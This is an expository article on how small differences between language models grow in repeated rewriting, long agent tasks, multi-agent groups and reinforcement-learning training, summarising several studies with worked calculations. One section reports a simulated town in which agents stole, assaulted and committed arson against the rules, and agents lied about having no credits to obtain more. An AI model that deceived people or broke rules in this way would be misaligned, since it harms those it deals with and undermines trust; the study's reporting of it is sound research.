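### Texts that models rewrite again and again

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran loops of this kind with six models that are now old. A model received a human-written text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. A fresh copy of the same model then received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. They ran 100 of these chains for each model and instruction, five from each of 20 starting texts. At each step, software measured the text's toxicity, positivity,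 length and difficulty (estimated in years of schooling).

Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero. Positivity changed little when the models only rephrased the text, but changed more under the two looser instructions. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. In most cases, the distribution of a property after many steps differed significantly from its distribution after one step, so testing single outputs wouldn't have predicted the later distribution.

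An attractor is a kind of text towards which a repeated process drifts from many starting points. To find attractors, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line for each property,

value after 50 steps = I + s × value at the start.

The slope s is the share of a difference between two starting texts that remains, on average, after 50 steps. If |s| is below 1, repeating the 50 steps brings the property closer to I/(1 − s), the position of the attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − |s|. For example, if the difficulty of two texts differs by ten years of schooling at the start and two years at the end, s is 0.2 and the strength is 0.8. If the difference shrinks by the same proportion at each step, that proportion is about 3%, which is the rate at which the starting text's influence on this one property fades.

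By this method, every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor. The attractors were strongest for toxicity, and stronger when the instruction left the model more freedom. Their positions varied between models, so loops running different models can start from the same text and drift towards different values. But the straight line can give a misleading position. With both Llama models, the positivity of the texts split into two clusters, and a single estimated position may lie between them, where few texts end up.

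When instructed to take inspiration from the text, Mistral 7B produced less toxic texts than Llama 3 8B after one step, but Llama's were much less toxic after nine. Nobody had shown the two models to be equivalent, so this reversal is evidence that the results are sensitive to the choice of model. Someone who picked the less toxic model by comparing single replies would have picked the wrong one for a nine-step loop.

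Toxicity and length are poor measures of whether the content survives. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. The texts were book summaries, film scripts and news, with 150 of each. A separate model split each text into individual facts and checked them against the original.

In one news item, slabs fall off a lorry and wreck a passing car worth £50,000, and the lorry driver is fined. After Llama 3.1 8B has translated the item into Thai and back ten times, the text describes a bus being fined $50,000. After 100 rounds, it describes a large rock hitting a small car and the car receiving $50,000 in compensation.

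Mistral 7B lost facts faster than Llama in all 18 combinations of language and kind of text. On news translated through French, the average slope of the factual score was −0.004 for Llama and −0.007 for Mistral. Through Thai, the slopes were −0.018 and −0.038. The standard errors are about half as large as the slopes, so the agreement across all 18 combinations is better evidence than any single comparison. Here too, nobody had first shown that the two models translate equally well. If Mistral was already the worse translator in a single round, a direct test could have found the difference without the loop.

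Mohamed and colleagues also ran chains with several languages and a model chosen at random for each translation. After ten rounds, the factual score was between 0.054 and 0.075, depending on the languages and models. After 100 rounds, it was 0.04 in every case. By then the chains had lost almost all of the original facts, so they had little left to differ on. Losing information makes two loops more alike, but it is a failure if the user wanted the loops to preserve that information.

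Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is, reduced the loss of facts. When Llama repeatedly translated 30 news items into French and back at a temperature of almost zero, the factual score dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed the same, presumably because the loop had reached texts that came back from translation nearly unchanged. Instructions that forbade adding or omitting details also preserved more facts. But a loop that settles on such a text keeps any difference that two versions of the model had introduced by then.

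### Tasks with many steps

Agents usually have to finish something, and one wrong step can spoil the result. Suppose a model performs each step correctly with probability p, independently of the other steps, and can't repair a mistake. It then completes H steps without error with probability pᴴ. Setting this equal to a target s and taking logarithms gives the number of steps that it completes with probability s:

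H = ln(s)/ln(p).

For a target success rate of s = 0.5, raising a model's per-step accuracy p from 0.990 to 0.995 doubles its horizon from 69 steps to 138. The same half-point increase from 0.900 to 0.905 lengthens the horizon only from 6.6 steps to 6.9.

The two models' success rates differ most at about 138 steps, where one succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time. After 1,000 steps both almost always fail, so they look alike again. Whether a company notices the difference depends on how long its tasks are. To have an 80% chance of detecting it from single steps, the company would need to test each model nearly 5,000 times.

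*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula and then tests its assumptions with a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of 100 common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word from the list and must add that word's number to a running total and reply with the new total.

Of the seven Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models tested, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen 3 32B, completed 15 turns without error in fewer than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 0.99 per turn, it would have completed 69 turns without error in about half of them. The models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, so the difficulty came from keeping track of the total.

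Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, even among those that did equally well on the first turn. This is at best a weak counterexample to the claim that models with equal scores are interchangeable in a loop, because the first-turn scores were close to 100%, and 100 runs per model can't distinguish an accuracy of 0.99 from 0.995.

Sinha and colleagues also let newer models reason first and measured how many words each could handle in a single turn while getting the sum right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If the formula applied, these figures would correspond to accuracies of 99.990% and 99.948% per word. A difference of 0.04 percentage points, too small for an ordinary benchmark to show, would then account for a fivefold difference in task length.

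#### Errors that lead to more errors

In a longer run, accuracy on each turn kept falling. It may have fallen because the prompt grows, because the prompt fills with the model's own mistakes, or both. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong, then tested the model on turn 100. They counted its answer as correct if it updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

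Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, even when the record contained no errors, though this drop almost disappeared in very large models. Accuracy fell further as the record contained more errors, and this happened in larger models too. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-prone record with more errors.

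Two models can therefore match on clean prompts but have different error rates in a loop. Suppose both err on 1% of turns when their record contains no errors. For each percentage point of errors in the record, the first model's error rate rises by 0.8 points and the second's by 0.5 points. In the long run, the first model's error share e satisfies e = 0.01 + 0.8e, which gives 5%. The second model's error share settles at 2%.

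Self-conditioning can't shorten the horizon H, because H is defined so that a run has already failed by the time the model reads its own first mistake. It matters in systems that continue after a mistake and might still recover, which include most agents. Sinha and colleagues read published records of failed agent runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a set of household tasks). They note that deciding which steps in such runs count as wrong is a matter of judgement.

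Qwen 3 models that reasoned before each answer showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Training may have taught them to produce a correct result rather than a plausible continuation. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the prompt, and their new reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers. Asking other models to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Two versions of a model may therefore behave alike in a loop with reasoning turned on and differently with it turned off.

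#### Self-correction

If a model can repair its mistakes, the formula for H is too pessimistic. We can describe this with the two-state chain again, using "right" and "wrong" as the states. If a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 per step and repairs a mistake with probability 0.2, it is right in 0.2/0.21, or 95%, of steps in the long run. A model that goes wrong half as often, with the same repair rate, is right in 98%. But if both models repair a mistake with probability only 0.01, they are right in 50% and 67% of steps. Frequent repair keeps the two models close because mistakes don't last long.

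Telling a model to correct its earlier errors doesn't guarantee that it will. Sinha and colleagues told models to check the previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma models did better at first, but the checking used up the prompt length sooner, and the models then failed more abruptly. The Qwen models that reason before answering hardly improved, and they often failed at the check itself, sometimes because of arithmetic errors.

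Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, and the fewer turns it saw, the longer it lasted. Dropping the earlier turns removes old mistakes from view. This is harmless here because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word, but an agent that must remember an instruction from its first turn can't discard its history.

#### Errors that occur together

The formula also assumes that errors on different steps are independent. Suppose one model fails each step independently with probability 0.01, while another fails every step in 1% of its runs and no steps in the rest. Both have a step accuracy of 99%, so they would score the same on a test of single steps. But the first completes 100 steps without error in 37% of runs, and the second does so in 99%.

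Real agents seem to lie somewhere in between. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, ran four models for up to 50 steps and found that errors on different steps of a run are correlated. They also proved that confidence estimates can be accurate for each step and still be wrong about the whole run. In their experiments, agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict errors better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

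### Two runs of the same agent

Attributing a difference between two runs to a new version requires knowing how much two runs of the old version differ. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave agents 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each of which involves fixing a reported fault in real software. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times.

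For each combination, the gap between the highest and lowest of its ten scores was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. The scores varied just as much at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely token. Rounding and the way servers group requests still make the output vary at that setting.

Half of all pairs of runs with the model DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness had diverged by the fifth token at a temperature of 1.0, and by the 56th at temperature 0. In one pair at temperature 0, another model produced the same 93 tokens in both runs, then wrote that it would "search" in one and "check" in the other. In the first run it searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while in the second it searched a whole directory and succeeded.

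The proof that exactly equal models are interchangeable concerns the probabilities of outcomes, not any particular run, so diverging runs don't refute it. Apart from hardware effects, each of these agents is exactly equal to itself. Its average score is fairly steady because luck largely cancels out over 500 tasks, but its results on single tasks vary. In its other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34% of the tasks on an average run, but it solved 53% at least once in five attempts and only 16% in all five. Two runs of one version therefore produce many negative flips, in which the second run fails a task that the first solved. A company that counts flips after an update has to subtract those that would have occurred anyway.

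According to Bjarnason and colleagues, a comparison needs about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of two points, and about 36 runs of each to have the same chance of detecting a difference of one point. Many published comparisons of agents rely on a single run.

### Does distortion grow faster than the number of steps?

If one token can decide whether a run succeeds, we might expect small errors to grow explosively over a long run. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, argue that they don't. They consider agents that call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software and data. At each step t, a number Δₜ between 0 and 1 measures how far the agent's response departs from the facts it should contain. It combines the share of facts that don't match with a distance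 between the texts' embeddings. The total distortion after T steps is

D(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T.

By definition, no step can add more than 1, so D(T) can't exceed T and its growth is at most linear, whatever the agent does. The theorem instead concerns how far the total in a single run can rise above its average over many runs.

The proof follows a forecast of the final total and updates it after every step. Such a sequence of forecasts is a martingale, which means that the next update is zero on average. Fan and colleagues assume that a step's influence on later steps fades by a factor β each time. If each response directly affects only one later query, no single step can then move the forecast by more than c = 1 + α/(1 − β), where α is at most 1 and measures how strongly a response affects what follows. A standard inequality for martingales implies that, with probability at least 1 − η,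 the total exceeds its average by less than

c√(2T ln(1/η)).

The excess thus grows at most with the square root of the number of steps, but for short runs this limit is too loose to be useful. With β = 0.7, α = 1 and η = 0.05, it allows an excess of about 34 after ten steps, although the total can't exceed 10. If the distortion averages 0.5 per step, roughly as it did in the experiments, the limit excludes no possible total before about 450 steps. The longest runs in the experiments had 60 steps. Fan and colleagues plot tighter limits because they calculated them for the particular pattern of decay that they assume.

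In the experiments, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered chains of questions. Distortion rose by a steady 0.50–0.55 per step. But the tools always returned the same stored answer to the same query, and the experimenters set the probability that a question would build on the previous ones. The experiments therefore didn't test how quickly influence fades in an agent that chooses its own next step. Fan and colleagues also report that distortion fell by 80% when they gave the embeddings more weight in the distortion measure, but this didn't change the agents' behaviour.

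The weak point is the assumption that influence fades. It fails if a model keeps reading its old mistakes and makes more because of them. It also fails if an early step closes off later options, as when an agent deletes a file or edits the wrong part of a program. A sum of small distortions can miss such cases too, since one wrong digit in an account number adds little to D(T) but sends the payment to the wrong account.

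Even if the assumption holds, the theorem compares runs of one agent with that agent's own average, so it doesn't limit how much two agents can differ. If one version averages 0.50 per step and its successor averages 0.55, their expected totals differ by 3 after 60 steps, and the gap grows in proportion to the number of steps.

A designer can also deliberately end the influence of earlier steps. Fan and colleagues recommend regularly checking the agent's information against an authoritative source. When β = 0.7, they suggest doing this about every nine steps, because a step's influence falls below 5% after that many. If such a check erases everything the loop has carried forward, two ε-close versions can be at most mε apart m steps later. In the customer-notes example, the software could discard the label after every 100 rewritings and have a person assign a new one from the original e-mails.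 The shares of urgent notes would then never differ by more than 0.1. If the model assigned the new label instead, the two versions could already differ at that point.

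## Several models talking to one another

Much of what each agent in a group reads comes from the other agents, whereas a model that keeps rewriting its own notes reads mostly its own earlier text. Replacing one agent's model can change the other agents' replies even if their models stay the same, because their prompts now contain the new model's text.

The effect also depends on how many agents the operator replaces. If the two versions are ε-close, coupled runs can first diverge only at a call to a replaced agent. Suppose 24 agents make 100 calls each and ε is 0.0001. Replacing every agent changes the probability of any event in the group by at most 0.24, and replacing one changes it by at most 0.01. For models that differ more than this, these limits soon become too loose to be useful, and we have to look at experiments.

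A group can also settle into any of several stable outcomes. Once every agent in a company files broken goods under "damaged", each keeps reading that label and has little reason to change it. The same would be true if they had all started with "defective". A tiny difference between two models may decide which label the group adopts.

### A slight lean in every agent

Suppose a company has N agents, half of which use the label "damaged" and half "defective". Two agents picked at random repeatedly compare labels, with a new pair picked each time. If they disagree, one of them, picked at random, queries its model for the better label, and both adopt the output. The model outputs "damaged" with probability p.

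Each disagreement raises the number of agents that use "damaged" by one with probability p and lowers it by one otherwise, until all agents use the same label. Probability theorists know this as the gambler's ruin problem. The group ends up with "damaged" with probability

1/(1 + rᵏ), where r = (1 − p)/p and k = N/2.

Let p be 0.49 for the old version and 0.51 for the new one. With two agents, the group's choice is as close to even as a single model's. With 24 agents, the group settles on "damaged" in 38% of runs with the old version and 62% with the new one. With 200 agents, the figures are 2% and 98%. The group amplifies the difference much as a majority vote over many calls does, even though the system has no programmed vote.

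If the company replaces only half of the 200 agents, chosen without regard to their labels, the two leans cancel and each label wins half the time.

### The naming game

Researchers who study how conventions arise use a similar set-up called the naming game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of language-model agents play it, usually 24 copies of one model. At each step, the software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't.

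Each agent's prompt contains its last five interactions: its own choice, its partner's choice, the points for each round and its running score. This memory is empty at the start. The prompt includes an instruction to maximise the agent's own points and describes a single partner, so the agent has no information that it belongs to a group. The software shuffles the list of names for every prompt so that a habit of picking the first item doesn't favour any name.

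When the list had ten names, groups of each of the four models came to use a single name. To find out why groups settled on some names more often than others, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to the letters Q and M. They asked each model, with its memory empty, for its first choice thousands of times, and then ran 40 groups of each model.

| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M, of 40 |
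|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50%, so a test of single agents would have shown no bias in any of the four models. Llama 3 chose Q slightly more often at first, yet all of its groups settled on M.

The preference for M comes from how the models react to a history of interactions. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this for Llama 3.1. After a match in its first interaction, an agent almost always repeats the name it chose, and after a mismatch it almost always switches to its partner's. This rule favors neither name, and M's share of second choices is still close to half, at 48.7%. Its share rises to 56% among third choices.

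Agents that have failed twice show the asymmetry. If an agent played M and then Q, and its partner played the other name each time, it chooses M next with probability 0.85. If the names in that history are swapped, the agent chooses Q next with probability only 0.45. The two probabilities would be equal if the model treated the names alike. Because of such differences, M appears more often in successful rounds, and success makes agents repeat it.

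Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are equal on first-round prompts, where ten thousand answers from each show no reliable difference. But when 24 copies of the same model play the game, Llama 3.1 settles on M in every run and Claude in about two thirds of runs, a gap very unlikely to be chance. This is a full counterexample to the claim that equivalence survives embedding, because the models had been measured as equal before the larger system produced different results.

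This result doesn't contradict the guarantees for nearly equal models, which apply only when the models are close on the prompts the system sends. After an agent's first interaction, every prompt it receives contains a history, and the models are not close on those prompts. Adding one past interaction to the test wouldn't have revealed Llama 3.1's preference for M either, which appears only at the third choice.

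Both of these models favour M, if they favour anything. By contrast, in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), groups choosing between the words "her" and "his" settle on "her" if they are made up of Qwen QwQ-32B or Phi-4 agents, and on "his" if they are made up of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 agents, although single agents of all four models have nearly the same initial preference.

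Flint and colleagues simulated these groups. They measured how likely each model is to choose each word in every possible state of an agent's memory, then drew the agents' choices from the stored probabilities. This is feasible because the game is small. With two words and a memory of five interactions, for example, there are only 1,365 possible histories, including those shorter than five interactions. The simulated groups behaved much like groups that called the models directly.

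The simulations also covered groups of different sizes. As in the example with the two labels, larger groups give more predictable results. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest of four sizes, and in 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. The preference can also reverse with size. A single Llama 3.1 agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay". Results from a trial with three agents may therefore not hold for thirty.

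Critics have objected that the models may recognise the naming game from their training data and reproduce the behaviour described there. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandon an established name for a stronger one with no outside pressure, and that not all models do this. The dispute hardly matters to someone replacing a model, because if the old and new models recall the same papers differently, their groups will still settle on different conventions.

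A more practical concern is that groups can differ by chance. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) asks whether a group's consensus reflects reasoning, bias or random sampling, using a naming game with meaningless labels and no rewards. In such a game, copies of one model can settle on different labels in different runs. So if the old version's group chooses one label and the new version's group chooses another, that is no evidence that the versions differ. Showing a difference requires comparing how often each label wins over many runs, which the 40 groups per model allow.

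### Replacing every agent or only some

In a mixed group, it matters which model has more influence on the others. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which a speaker says a label and a listener adds it to a memory of the last 20 labels it has heard. The labels are random strings, and the prompt doesn't mention a reward or a goal of agreement. Each model's agents start with memories full of that model's label, so the winning label identifies the model that led the group.

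When two models from the same family each supplied half of a group of 24, the label of the larger or more capable model usually won. It did so in 67% of runs for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude and 83% for Qwen 3.5.

Suppose all 24 agents run on the smaller Claude model, and half start with each label. If the model has no preference between the labels, each wins half the time. Running the 12 agents that start with one label on the larger model instead raises that label's chance of winning to about 81%. Switching the other 12 to the larger model as well brings it back to half.

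Minegishi and colleagues explain the larger model's advantage by how strongly a model repeats the majority label in its memory. They give each model a number w for this strength. Let x be the share of label 1 in what the agents say, and let w₁ and w₂ be the strengths of the models that brought labels 1 and 2. For two labels, their equation becomes

rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(w₁x − w₂(1 − x)).

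Label 1 therefore becomes more common when x is above the tipping point, w₂/(w₁ + w₂), and less common when x is below it. For Gemma 4, the estimates of w are 3.44 for the largest model and 2.52 for the smallest, which puts the tipping point for the largest model's label at about 42%. In a group of 24 small Gemma agents, replacing ten with the largest model would fall just short of that share, and replacing eleven would exceed it. This is a rough extrapolation, because the estimates come from groups with equal numbers of three models, and chance determines the outcome of many individual runs.

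When Minegishi and colleagues mixed three models of similar size (27 to 32 billion parameters) from different families, no model clearly dominated, and their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs. A company that replaces some of its agents with a similar-sized model may therefore see less of this effect, though the result comes from a single combination of models.

Groups of models that have all settled on the same name may still react differently to newcomers. Flint Ashery and colleagues took groups of 24 agents that all used M and added agents programmed always to say Q. Converting the group to Q took five of these agents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten with Llama 3.1 and sixteen with Llama 2. Before the newcomers arrived, an observer who saw only the names in use could not have told the groups apart.

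#### Debates between two models

Open-ended conversations can have attractors even though they have no fixed list of possible outcomes. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one agent in favour and the other against. The two agents ran on the same model in self-play and on different models in mixed play. Ko and Geiping turned each reply into an embedding and compared where the debates ended.

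Self-play debates began with similar text and then diverged, and each model's debates ended in their own region. This also happened when the agents had no assigned side, and repeated runs ended in similar places. The regions correspond to recognisable habits. For example, Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and Grok 4.1 was the least likely to agree.

To measure influence in mixed play, Ko and Geiping calculated how far a model moves from its own self-play endpoint towards its partner's. Let s_A and s_B be the embeddings of the final replies of models A and B in self-play, and let m be the embedding of A's final reply in a debate with B. The pull on A is

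α = (m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|².

α is 0 if A ends where it would have ended in self-play, and 1 if it ends where B would have. Claude Haiku moved least, averaging 0.27, while Gemini Flash averaged 0.54 and Nemotron 0.59. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest value, 0.67, but its only listed partner is GPT-4o mini. These figures probably overstate the partner's influence somewhat, because two self-play debates on the same topic also end in slightly different places, and random variation in s_A makes α positive on average even if the partner has no effect.

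Two models often influence each other unequally. When Gemini Flash debated Claude Haiku, its α was 0.48 higher than Claude's. So if a company runs two Gemini agents and replaces one with Claude, the remaining Gemini agent may adapt more than the Claude agent does. Claude's partners also began to comment more on the conversation. On average, the distance between two models' endpoints was 24% smaller in mixed play than in self-play. It was 68% smaller when GPT-4o mini was paired with GPT-4.1 nano, but no smaller when Grok 4.1 was paired with Gemini Flash.

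Replies in a mixed pair also moved away from the line between its members' usual endpoints, by about 0.8 of the line's length. We therefore can't predict how an old agent and a new one will behave together just from knowing how two old agents do and how two new ones do. Ko and Geiping hadn't first shown any of the models to be equivalent, so their results are evidence that conversations are sensitive to the choice of model, but not counterexamples to the claim that equivalence survives in larger systems.

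### Ten agents in a simulated town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) places ten agents for 15 days in a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. The agents can talk, trade, keep diaries, vote on rules, steal from each other and set buildings on fire, although the rules forbid theft, violence and arson. An agent dies if it runs out of energy or if the others vote to remove it.

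Akkil and colleagues set up five towns with the same roles, rules and starting conditions, and changed only the models. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth had two or three agents running on each model. The table shows the share of the agents' actions that were thefts, assaults or arson.

| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violations in its own town | Violations in the mixed town |
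|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The Grok town died out within four days, after a wave of violence. The GPT-5-mini town had little violence, but its agents didn't coordinate, never voted and also died out. Three agents survived in the mixed town.

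Most of the differences between towns come from changing every agent's model. In the mixed town, Grok agents kept their model but had different neighbours, and they broke the rules about a tenth as often as Grok agents did in the all-Grok town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the better-behaved majority restrained them. The behaviour of the ten agents in the all-Grok town was therefore a poor guide to that of the three Grok agents in the mixed town, and vice versa.

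However, the Grok town lasted only four days, so the two rates cover different lengths of time and very different situations. Agents running the same model also varied. Of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, one broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions and another in 0.6%. That gap is much wider than the one between Gemini's averages in the two towns.

The towns' ranking depends on what one counts. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, but that town had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits and said it had none left, when the town's records showed that it still had some.

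Akkil and colleagues report one run per town in detail. They say that repeated runs had the same overall character but different numbers, and they make no claim about how the models rank. They also did not first show that any two of the models were equivalent. The results are strong evidence that such a town is sensitive to its model, but they cannot show whether two models that look alike in ordinary tests would produce different towns.

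### Different models, similar groups

Some group behaviour hardly depends on the model. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three agents talk without a topic or task. They use "semantic collapse" to mean that a conversation covers an ever narrower range of meanings, even if its vocabulary keeps growing. They ran five models for 1,000 rounds, and tested changes to the set-up in runs that mostly lasted 200 rounds.

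The conversations levelled off with every model family tested. After hundreds of rounds, the text was still close in meaning to the first ten rounds, with an average cosine distance of 0.19 between their embeddings (0 would mean no measurable difference). Online discussions between people on the same topics ranged more widely. None of 13 kinds of change reliably helped, including higher temperatures, different prompts and groups that mixed several models. A single model reading its own text levelled off in much the same way, so interaction between models may not be the cause.

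If a company cares only about whether its agents' discussions stay varied, replacing one of these models with another would probably make little difference. But the content the conversations narrowed towards differed between models, and a classifier could still identify which model had written text from late in a conversation. Groups of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna drifted towards more collectivist language, while groups of Phi-4 and GPT-4-mini drifted towards more individualist language. Here too, nobody had shown the models to be equivalent beforehand. With three runs per condition, Kong and colleagues could also easily have missed moderate differences between models or small benefits from changes to the set-up.

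Two different models can also fall into a loop together. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup*, connected versions of Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B that were trained only to continue text. Each read the other's last output and added up to 50 tokens. In 35 of 50 conversations, the models were repeating the same or similar phrases within 25 turns. One conversation began with a sentence about train stations at night and ended in a list of local shops the speaker liked to visit. Maiti and colleagues didn't pair either model with a copy of itself, so it isn't clear whether both models tend towards such loops or one leads the other into them.

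A very short prompt can affect whether a mixed group of models looks uniform. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026), seven models discussed a project, such as a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000. Two other models marked each message for five traits, including small talk, taking the lead and agreeing with others. When each model worked alone, four of the five traits never appeared. In a group, all five appeared, and some models showed them much more than others. As in the naming game, models that scored the same alone behaved differently in a group. This evidence is weaker than the naming game's, though, because a model working alone has nobody to agree with or lead.

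El Kandoussi compared the agents' profiles on a scale where 1 means the same mix of traits. Different models in a group averaged 0.56, while copies of one model averaged 0.85. These groups had a two-line system prompt that gave the agent's name and the names of the others. Without a system prompt, the different models averaged 0.89, which made them about as alike as copies of one model. The profiles cover only the kinds of remark the agents made, and two groups with the same profile could still recommend quite different apps.

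## Systems that train on a model's output or weights

The models in the loops and groups above kept the same weights. Many companies, however, fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The company in the opening example might fine-tune its e-mail model on replies that its staff have corrected, and later do the same with the vendor's new version. The two fine-tuned models could then behave differently even if the old and new versions were exactly equal. The guarantee for exactly equal models covers only systems that use nothing but the models' text. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and models with different weights can produce the same text.

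### Equal outputs from different weights

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and computes f(x) = abx. It returns x whether (a, b) is (1, 1) or (2, 0.5), so no input can distinguish the two versions. Suppose both versions are then trained to return 0 for x = 1, with half the squared output, ½(ab)², as the error. Gradient descent subtracts from each weight the learning rate times the slope of the error with respect to that weight. Since ab = 1 at the start, the slope with respect to a is b, and the slope with respect to b is a.

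With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights of the first version fall to 0.9, and its output for x = 1 becomes 0.81. In the second version, a falls from 2 to 1.95 and b from 0.5 to 0.3, so the output becomes 0.585. In general, one step takes the output from 1 to

1.01 − 0.1(a² + b²).

The product ab can be calculated from the outputs before training, but a² + b² cannot. A version with weights (10, 0.1) also returns x at first, but the same step changes its output to −8.99, which is much further from the target than before. In many larger networks too, doubling the weights that lead into a unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves every output unchanged.

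Training a different model on the component's text is safer. If two models are exactly equal, the texts they write have the same distribution, and so does any model trained on them. Training can make exactly equal models behave differently only when it uses their own weights.

A more extreme case is the fexpr, a kind of function in some programming languages. An ordinary function receives the value of its argument, so its result can't depend on whether the programmer wrote 4 or 2 + 2. A fexpr receives the argument's code instead, so it can return one result for a sum and another for a plain number. In *The Theory of Fexprs is Trivial* (1998), Mitchell Wand added this ability to the λ-calculus and proved that two expressions are then contextually equivalent only if they are identical up to the names of their bound variables. Contextual equivalence is still a congruence in such a language,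 but it is useless for replacing a part with a different one.

Gradient descent is less sensitive to differences in weights than a fexpr is to differences in code. The versions with (a, b) = (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) stay equivalent after any number of training steps, because swapping a and b only relabels the weights, much like renaming a variable.

### One set of weights in two programs

Training can go differently depending on which program runs the model, even when the weights are the same. The best-studied case is reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. One round of training on mathematics problems goes as follows.

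1. The inference engine, a program built for fast text generation such as vLLM, writes several answers to each problem.
2. A checker scores every answer, for instance with 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software subtracts the average score for the same problem. The remainder is the answer's advantage.
4. The training engine, a separate program, computes for each token how to change the weights so that the token becomes more likely. It multiplies this change by the advantage and adds up the results for all tokens.
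5. The software copies the updated weights to the inference engine, and the next round begins.

The calculation in step 4 would be correct if the tokens came from the training engine's distribution, p, but they come from the inference engine's distribution, q, which differs slightly because of the rounding and expert-selection effects described earlier.

Suppose the training engine gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each at some point in an answer, and both words lead to equally good results, with an advantage of 1. Each sampled "yes" then pushes the model towards "yes" by 0.5, and each "no" pushes it away by 0.5. If words are sampled with the training engine's probabilities, the pushes cancel on average. If the inference engine samples "yes" with probability 0.6, the average push towards "yes" is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so training favours "yes" even though "no" is just as good.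 With an advantage of −1, it would favour "no".

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) calls this push the drift. Subtracting the average score in step 3 doesn't remove the drift. This makes the advantages for one problem average zero over whole answers, but they still tend to be positive at points on the way to a right answer and negative after a mistake.

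The typical gap between the engines is small. With an inference engine that stores weights in 8 bits, Li, Zhou and Lan measured a gap in log probability of about 0.02 nats per token, or about 2% in probability. With a 16-bit engine, the gap was below 0.001 nats. Rare tokens differ far more. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports gaps of nearly 1 nat, or a factor of about 2.7, in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. In one answer by a larger model, the inference engine produced "The problem states that there exist real numbers", while the training engine's most likely continuation after "states" was a colon and a line break.

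The same paper tests whether such gaps matter by removing them. Its inference engine, VeXact, computes exactly the same token probabilities as the training engine. In a run with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, training with vLLM went well for 280 steps. Then the average score on the training problems fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on a separate competition test fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the two scores continued to improve and reached 0.753 and 0.534.

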